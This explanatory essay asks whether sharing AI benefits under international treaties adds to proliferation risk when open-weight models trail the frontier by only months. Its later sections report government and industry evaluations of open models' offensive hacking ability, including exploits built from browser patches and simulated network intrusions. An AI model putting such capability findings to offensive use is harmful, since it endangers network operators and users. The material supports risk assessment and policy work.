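# Does sharing AI benefits add to proliferation when capability spreads quickly anyway?

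## What would AI agreements share, and why might it make no difference?

International agreements to limit advanced AI exist mostly as drafts. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several proposals to cap how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Many also offer the countries that sign a share of AI's benefits: scientific results, use of the systems, computer chips, and occasionally money. This is usually called benefit sharing. Without it, a country with no AI industry of its own may see little point in accepting limits and inspections.

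A general-purpose AI system that can help medical researchers may also help someone build a biological weapon. Critics therefore fear that sharing such systems would add to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states and groups. A common reply is that these capabilities spread anyway. Members might be able to download an equivalent system for free less than a year after a treaty gives them access to one, in which case the sharing clause would change very little.

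In June 2026, China pitched free AI to developing countries while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The next month, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

### What counts as sharing

The most detailed map of the options comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term for efforts to help other countries get at what AI yields, whether in money or in wider social good, and to "accelerate" their access to it. The word "accelerate" already concedes something, namely that part of this access would come without any effort, only later. They sort the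 efforts by what changes hands:

- Development resources are the inputs for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model. In a summary of the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis give the example of states pooling computing power much as they pool resources for particle physics at CERN.
- Access to systems means using models that someone else has built, through an app, through an interface that lets other software call the model, or by downloading the model outright. A company might charge less in poorer countries, or a government might finance exports of its own country's AI.
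- Financial proceeds are money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and enlarge their aid budgets, though Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

People have different reasons for wanting AI benefits shared. Some want faster growth in poor countries, and some want those countries to have a say in how the technology develops. Leading AI states may want customers and allies. For a treaty, the most important motive is bargaining, since a government can offer the benefits only to countries that follow common safety rules.

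### What the drafts offer

The bargain has a precedent in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear activities. In return, Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for that purpose. In GovAI's terms, this promise extends to development resources, so a member can expect help with building reactors as well as with using their electricity.

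Article IV of the NPT is the obvious model for a sharing clause in an AI treaty. The AI drafts keep its exchange of restraint for shared benefits but weaken the promise to share. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, acknowledges the NPT as one of several sources and would ban AI systems above a set amount of training computation. The draft's sharing clause, Article VII, is a single sentence in which each state undertakes to work in good faith towards measures ensuring that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally". It specifies no fund, institution or timetable. Article II forbids the transfer, possession and use of anything above the cap, so any benefits the parties shared would have to come from systems below it.

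Article V of the NPT also uses the phrase "potential benefits", offering states without nuclear weapons those of peaceful nuclear explosions, while Article I barred the transfer of the explosives themselves to them. Some drafters of AI agreements want a roughly similar arrangement, in which states receive what the technology produces but not the technology itself.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one secure international facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. The consortium would divide the benefits equitably among signatory states. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, building on those of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. These results would have to pass a safety check before release, but sharing a finding with one more country costs almost nothing. Later,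 if the consortium judged its general-purpose systems safe enough, member states might deploy them, which would bring large profits to divide as well. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more states may directly reduce security, so they would let many states join the moratorium on development elsewhere but few take part in the most advanced research.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause any model that public safety institutes judged too risky. They consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for states to join. Yet their recommended provisions include audits, reporting duties and oversight of the chip supply, but no clause on benefit sharing.

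The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, has no article on sharing either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the principle in the preamble, which is modelled on the NPT's and includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". Under Article VI, parties may normally sell AI chips to one another, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial, which Scher and colleagues describe as an incentive to join. They are warier of chip-making equipment, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Any transfer of that equipment needs the agreement of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. Article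 XIII gives no party access to another's models without the owner's consent, and Article VIII bars members from sharing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources, which would let nations benefit without running full AI programmes of their own, only in an appendix on preparatory steps. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states would likewise take part to keep their access to advanced chips.

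None of these clauses requires anyone to hand over a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, released or not. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by proposing a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would spread access to cutting-edge systems. It adds that the Collaborative might be unable to distribute these systems widely because they are dual-use, suited to both civilian and harmful purposes. The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* includes the restriction in its definition of benefit sharing, which must happen "under conditions of safety", and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. So the critics' fear applies less to the current drafts than to the chips and to how negotiators might later interpret a sentence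 as open-ended as Miotti's Article VII.

### Redundant or risky?

Dennis and colleagues list several difficulties with benefit sharing, two of which are in tension. One is that sharing may be redundant, because ordinary markets may spread AI's benefits quickly. They report that by early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, prices for the leading models were falling, and most of the world could already use free models near the frontier.

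Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing may increase risk, perhaps enough to outweigh the benefits. It could put capable systems within reach of more people who would misuse them for surveillance or weapons design, and it could make oversight harder. Helping more developers reach the frontier could also increase competition, and developers under pressure may skimp on safety testing.

How much weight each warning deserves depends on the baseline, which is how capability would spread without the sharing clause. Much capability spreads through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. With a closed model, outsiders can use only the developer's service, and the developer can monitor them and cut them off. Many open-weight models come from fast followers, developers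 that reproduce frontier results soon after they appear. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and the day a given actor can get it another way. It may differ between a rival superpower and a small terrorist group.

If a country would gain a capability within a few months without a sharing clause, the clause does little good or harm, because the country's hospitals would soon have had the tool anyway. If the capability would otherwise take ten years to arrive, the clause could do a great deal of both. Fast diffusion therefore strengthens the warning that sharing is redundant and weakens the warning that it is risky. Anyone who presses both warnings at full strength would have to explain how capability can spread quickly and slowly at once.

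Benefits and dangers need not spread at the same speed. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. They also estimate that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month at the time, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. A health ministry needs networks, trained staff and a budget before a free model is of much use to it. A few skilled people bent on harm may need far less, in which case the danger would spread without outside help but the benefits would not.

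According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a UN scientific panel advised in November 2026 that countries can benefit by adapting open-weight models or building narrower systems, and that the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models remain uncertain. People usually cite this sort of finding as evidence that withholding frontier models is futile, but if older models already deliver most of the benefits, it is equally good evidence that sharing frontier models is unnecessary.

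### Two views of a short lag

On the short-lag view, sharing adds little risk because a government refused a capability today will soon get it anyway. One rough guide to the wait is the American lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes is seven. Nobody can undo past releases, either. Even Scher and colleagues, who would ban large training runs outright, accept that stopping people from using weights already in circulation is not feasible. And a country that one supplier turns away can go to another, so the first supplier loses its business and goodwill.

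On a stronger version of this view, sharing lowers risk. No one supervises the use of a downloaded model. If a treaty instead offers cheap use of a closed model through a service that enforces usage rules, some users may switch to it from downloaded models. The offer may also attract members to the treaty, a possibility that Ho and colleagues raise but call speculative. On this view, a sharing clause gives recipients a few months' head start, but it may also lead to inspections and limits on development that would not otherwise exist.

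On the frontier-access view, even a short lead, or access to the very best models, can decide outcomes, so sharing either matters a great deal. The first argument for this view is that a country seven months behind does not catch up after seven months, because by then the leader has moved on. A one-off gift of a model saves the recipient one seven-month wait, while a standing right to the newest models closes the gap for as long as the treaty lasts. Describing that right as a seven-month speedup leaves out most of its effect.

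The first months after a capability appears may also be the most dangerous. Scher and colleagues are arguing for a halt to AI progress, not about sharing, but they expect that even where defence wins in the end, there will be a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. An attacker who gets the capability during that period is more dangerous than one who gets it afterwards. They also think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, far more capable systems might follow within months or a few years. If that is right, a six-month lead at the wrong moment could matter more than a lead of several years does today.

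A treaty might also give countries more than they would get as AI spreads without one. A country that downloads a model gets none of the chips needed to run it at scale and little of the skill used to make it, but a clause on development resources could provide both. Withholding a capability by mistake is also easier to correct than sharing one by mistake. A government that withholds a capability can share it next year, but Dennis and colleagues observe that some forms of sharing are practically impossible to reverse.

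The two camps could agree on the exact length of the lag and still disagree. The short-lag camp cares whether a dangerous actor ever gets a capability, while the frontier-access camp cares who gets it first and what they, or those defending against them, manage to do before everyone else has it.

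## How can the added risk of sharing be worked out?

Suppose a treaty gives twelve countries a model that can find serious flaws in software, four months before they could have downloaded an equally good one. Someone in one of those countries might use it to attack a hospital network. After those four months, the same person could have done this without the treaty, so the treaty adds only part of the danger. That part is the marginal risk, the risk that an act adds to what would have existed without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) contrast it with absolute risk, the total amount. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability reliably, but researchers can at least compare two models.

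The answer depends heavily on the baseline. AI companies have measured against human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, their own previous model and a competitor's model. None of these quite fits a sharing clause, whose baseline is a forecast for each recipient. People can disagree about such forecasts in good faith.

### The framework for open models

The usual method comes from the dispute over whether companies should release model weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, they ask an analyst to take six steps:

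1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate answers.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something. If a model only repeats biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia, it adds little.
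5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the new risk, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could run such tools first and fix what they found, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and there were already victims. The risk differed even though both kinds of model were free to download, so negotiators would need a separate estimate for each capability they meant to share.

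The cybersecurity conclusion also dates from February 2024, and it depends on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Anyone assessing a 2026 model would have to redo the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies did not by themselves demonstrate an increase in risk. This does not show that the studies were wrong or that there was no increase. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

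The framework applies reasonably well to a sharing clause, since Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model. But it does not explicitly account for time, and a sharing clause mostly changes when a country gets something. It also gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

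### How companies use it, and what critics say

OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, 2026) describes how researchers first trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, for example by having it practise hacking exercises. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. The researchers concluded that the release would do limited new harm.

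Companies also apply the idea to their safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that, of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Such a company might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones, reasoning that determined criminals would use the rival's model instead.

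Williams and colleagues doubt that this reasoning holds as often as companies suppose. It holds only if bad actors know that the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Each condition could fail for a treaty as well. An official in a recipient country may not know that a free model can already do the job, may have no chips to run it on, or may get further by pairing it with the shared one. A clause could then add risk even after the lag has supposedly ended. Accidents are a separate problem, because they tend to increase with the number of people using a risky model, however many similar models exist.

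Other critics object that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. If every developer compares its model with the latest ones, each release can look nearly harmless while the total danger rises to an unacceptable level. Developers often do not specify which baseline they mean, and some use both. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for new biological weapons, but elsewhere takes into account the risks from other companies' current systems.

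The forum post *marginal risk is bs* also argues that a company can always shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10%. In an example from one reply to the post, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe by then. The first to succeed settles the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers, so any one of the three could correctly say that it adds less than three percentage points.

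Older industries use relative measures too. European transport regulators require new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But safety-critical industries usually set absolute limits, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of competitors' safety records.

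These objections seem right about using marginal risk as an excuse, but they do not show that it is the wrong measure of what a sharing clause changes. A government can accept that a clause adds little risk and still find the total intolerable, in which case it should next reduce the total. Anthropic's policy goes some way towards this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks and, if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, to have its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the risk report. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that an escape clause of this kind can tempt a company to argue that an increase is small when it is not. Diplomats who badly want a treaty signed would feel a similar temptation.

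### An illustration with numbers

A simple sum can show how much a short lag limits the added risk. Let N be the number of recipients, L the number of months by which the treaty brings a capability forward, and h each recipient's chance per month of causing a serious incident. From month L onwards the recipients would have had the capability anyway, so the two futures differ only in the first L months. If h does not rise over time, sharing adds at most

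N × h × L expected incidents.

In an invented example, sharing gives 12 recipients a capability four months early, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of causing an incident, or about one incident every 17 years. Sharing then adds 12 × 0.005 × 4 = 0.24 expected incidents. If the recipients' incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is roughly one in five.

The result is just as sensitive to h as to L, but the short-lag view concentrates on L, and nobody has measured h. A lag of seven months instead of four changes the result by less than a factor of two, while an estimate of h could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The limit also holds only if h does not rise. If recipients become more dangerous with practice, those who started four months early will still have four months more practice long after everyone else has the tool.

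Hopefully, h more often falls as defenders find flaws, fix software and learn what attacks look like. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the general point that how well society can limit the harm from a dangerous capability depends on the time between its disclosure to governments and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. This interval is roughly the adaptation window, which is the time available to prepare defences between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

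To include it in the sum, let the monthly chance t months after the capability first appears be h·e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how slowly defences improve. With τ at six months, the chance falls to 37% of its starting value after six months and to 14% after a year. Adding up the risk over the head start gives

N × h × τ × (1 − e^(−L/τ)) expected incidents.

With the same inputs, this comes to about 0.18 incidents. If the recipients had held the capability from the start and kept it forever, they would have caused N × h × τ = 0.36 incidents in total. The four-month head start therefore accounts for 49% of that total.

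| Head start | Added incidents if h stays constant | Added incidents if defences improve | Share of the 0.36 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.06 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 4 months | 0.24 | 0.18 | 49% |
| 7 months | 0.42 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 12 months | 0.72 | 0.31 | 86% |

A short lag caps the added risk, as the short-lag view holds, but the months it covers are the most dangerous ones, as the frontier-access view would predict. The percentage can mislead on its own, however. If defences improved much faster, with τ at two months, the same head start would account for 86% of the recipients' total risk but add only 0.10 incidents, because the total would be so small.

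If recipients got the capability under the treaty two months after it first appeared, instead of immediately, they would still keep half their head start, and the added risk would fall from 0.18 to 0.07. The delay helps only if somebody uses the two months to fix things.

### What the sum leaves out

The crudest simplification is to give every recipient the same lag. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a laboratory deciding how to release a model with both civilian and harmful uses. Withholding the model delays only actors who have no other route to a similar capability. Commey assumes that each kind of actor finds a substitute at a random time, at an average rate λ. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release raises its chance of having the capability at that point by the same amount. Commey multiplies this increase by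 how useful the model is to the actor to get the gain in expected capability.

In Commey's baseline case, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. Immediate release raises the adversaries' chance of having the capability a year later by 39 percentage points and the defenders' chance by 50. Opportunistic attackers with almost no other route to the capability gain nearly the full benefit of the model. The waiting times are assumptions, and Commey adds that a larger gain for defenders does not by itself justify release.

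The average lag across a treaty's members can therefore hide which of them add the most risk. If h stays constant, one country that would otherwise have waited four years adds as much risk as twelve that would each have waited four months.

Commey's model also leaves out the chance that recipients leak what they receive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability immediately reaches 50 outside groups, each as dangerous as a recipient. If those groups would have had it within four months anyway, the leak adds 0.10 expected incidents at constant h. If they would have waited two years, it adds 0.60, which is more than twice the direct risk from the twelve recipients. Sharing can therefore add substantial risk even when the recipients would soon have had the capability anyway, if the groups they might leak to would have waited much longer.

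Some harms do not build up month by month. If the outcome of a contest depends on who gets a capability first, multiplying a monthly risk by four is almost no help in estimating the value of a four-month lead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) worry in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that even joint safety research could help a rival catch up or expose sensitive information.

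The benefits of sharing also arrive L months early. Some reduce risk directly, since a recipient's hospitals and banks could use the model to find their own weaknesses. Commey considers giving selected defenders a model before its public release, and points out that they get an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before that release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and get the model four months before the public, their chance of doing this is about 42% at Commey's rate for adversaries. Giving them the model a year before the public would raise the chance only to 64%, because adversaries keep looking for a substitute in the meantime. Slow defenders may therefore get little protection from early access.

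The treaty can also change the baseline. If it slowed the release of open-weight models, the lag L would be longer, and a forecast based on today's lag would underestimate the risk the clause adds.

### A single transfer and a standing clause

So far, the treaty has handed over one capability once, and the added risk stops growing after a few months. A standing clause renews the recipients' head start with every new model, so they hold each new dangerous capability during the worst months, before defences are ready.

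If one new dangerous capability appears each year, the earlier figure of 0.24 expected incidents per capability adds up to 2.4 over a ten-year treaty. With improving defences, the figure of 0.18 adds up to about 1.8. Later capabilities may well be more dangerous than earlier ones, which would push both totals higher. The lag limits the risk from each capability, but the total keeps growing until either the treaty or AI progress ends.

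With a standing clause, a moving baseline can also hide the total added risk. If officials review the clause every year and treat everything already shared as part of the background, they will find an addition of 0.18 each time and never see the total of 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar warning about open-weight models, where small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing the whole series of transfers with a world in which the clause had never existed, though that comparison becomes more speculative every year.

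They would at least have something left to decide, since members can suspend a standing clause before the next model is due.

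## How far behind the frontier are freely available models?

The main example above assumes that L, the head start a treaty gives, is four months. If a treaty shares a model on the day it comes out, L equals the lag, which several organisations now estimate from test scores. Their estimates range from about two months to ten, and can differ by months for the same model.

### Counting the days

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score on some set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's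 weights on November 4, 2026, which was 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight developer had released anything better in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on December 1 with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. For older models, Raschka gives launch lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

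The lag is shortest when an open model launches, then grows by a day every day until the next good open model arrives. If developers released one every four months, each 64 days behind the frontier at launch, the lag would climb from 64 days to about 184 before each new release, and average 124. Quoting only the launch figure would therefore understate the average lag by about half.

The lag also depends on whether the recipient needs a copy of the weights or only access to the model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, people could use the model through the company's own service from the day it was announced in late October, with the weights to follow by November 4. Users willing to rely on Moonshot's servers therefore waited about twelve days less than those who wanted their own copy.

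All these figures measure past lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), distinguishes two questions: how old are the closed models that today's best open model can match, and when will open models match today's best closed model? Treaty negotiators need the answer to the second question, but only the first can be answered now. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in early December with 368 points, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score. Past lags are a good guide to future ones only if open developers keep catching up at the same pace.

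### General capability

The most widely used averages come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how much later the first open-weight model reached each score on the index than the first closed model did. The average lag since January 2023 was about 3.5 months (given as three in the headline figure), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while.

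In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. It resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher would have raised the average to six months. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months is within that estimate's uncertainty, and may partly come from the change of method.

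The analysis of 17 benchmarks used a stricter selection of data. It set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024 and crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed on January 20, 2025. That lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, matches Raschka's figure for R1 from a different index. With help from an AI model, the analysis excluded thresholds that some untested model had probably crossed first, which left about 110 data points.

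Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The paper attributes this difference to developers of open models either failing to remove test questions from their training data or deliberately training their models for the tests. It also suggests, with little data, that the gap on real work may be even larger. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

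Private tests could overstate the gap. People who run them often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. For unfamiliar work, eight to ten months is probably closer to the truth than four to six, but it may be slightly too high.

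### Hacking

Most of the evidence on dangerous capability concerns hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that the institute's staff had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

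The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The upper end comes from simulated company networks, which a model must break into step by step without help. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

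The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reaches a similar result with different tests. The model's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Its overall ability was further behind the frontier, close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

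Kimi K3 seems to have been further behind in hacking than in general ability. On Raschka's general index it was only 95 days behind at release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it far below the leading American models. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an average of 76% for the leaders. The leaders achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice on the target, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learnt partly from the answers of Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests.

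On the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has got it inside. Real networks would be harder, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. They could run only a few tests before the weights were released.

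In October 2026, using Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the long end of the British range, but the tests differ too much to show that the gap widened over the summer.

The same lag in months can also represent very different gaps in capability. In July the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, and wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". The British tests support this. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February, before those jumps, so its four-month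 lag could not show how long open models would take to repeat them, as the institute warned.

Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. The 64-day lag in Raschka's comparison therefore probably understates how far K3.1 Pro lags in hacking, at least until somebody trains the skill back in.

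A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model could have done the same in the spring, but that made no difference to the people using those releases.

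### Biology

No one seems to have published an estimate of the lag for biology, although biological weapons are among the main fears about sharing. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, not whether their answers were correct.

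On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. If textbook knowledge were all that mattered, the lag would be close to zero. But this evidence is indirect, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from growing a pathogen, and developers may have trained their models for such a well-known test.

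The other evidence comes from OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. In that test, gpt-oss fell short of o3, which was released almost four months earlier, but may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. If both results hold, the lag in biology in August 2025 was probably more than three and a half months. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the much stronger open models of 2026. A negotiator who used the hacking figures to estimate the lag in biology would be guessing, and AISI explicitly advises against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

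### One model, five lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how far the estimates can differ when the model stays the same.

| How the lag was measured | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks | more than 7 months |
| US government tests, some of them private | about 8 months |

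The two hacking figures come from AISI. DeepSeek's own judgement comes from its technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The first and last figures come from CAISI (2026), whose staff fixed their benchmarks in advance so that they could not pick the ones that suited them.

CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

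p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

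That gap hardly appears on some individual tests. On a public set of school competition problems in mathematics, DeepSeek's model got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%. Practice for public tests probably explains part of why the first gap is so small. Another reason is that a test can no longer separate strong models once they all score nearly full marks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all models with one fixed set is a mistake. But replacing the tests makes scores from different versions of an index hard to compare, which is why Raschka avoided Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index.

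Which model is ahead can depend on the index. When K3.1 Pro appeared, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had beaten GPT-6 Astra on that Intelligence Index. In the same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place among all models on Epoch AI's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A reader who saw only the first result could have concluded that open models had caught up with OpenAI.

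Freely available models tend to trail the frontier by more on long tasks than on short ones, because a model that makes a small mistake on each step is much more likely to fail over 30 steps than over three. This gap can close quickly, though. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found K3 much more reliable over a long attack than GLM-5.2, which had come out only weeks before. K3 still had no confirmed successes on the firm's harder set of problems.

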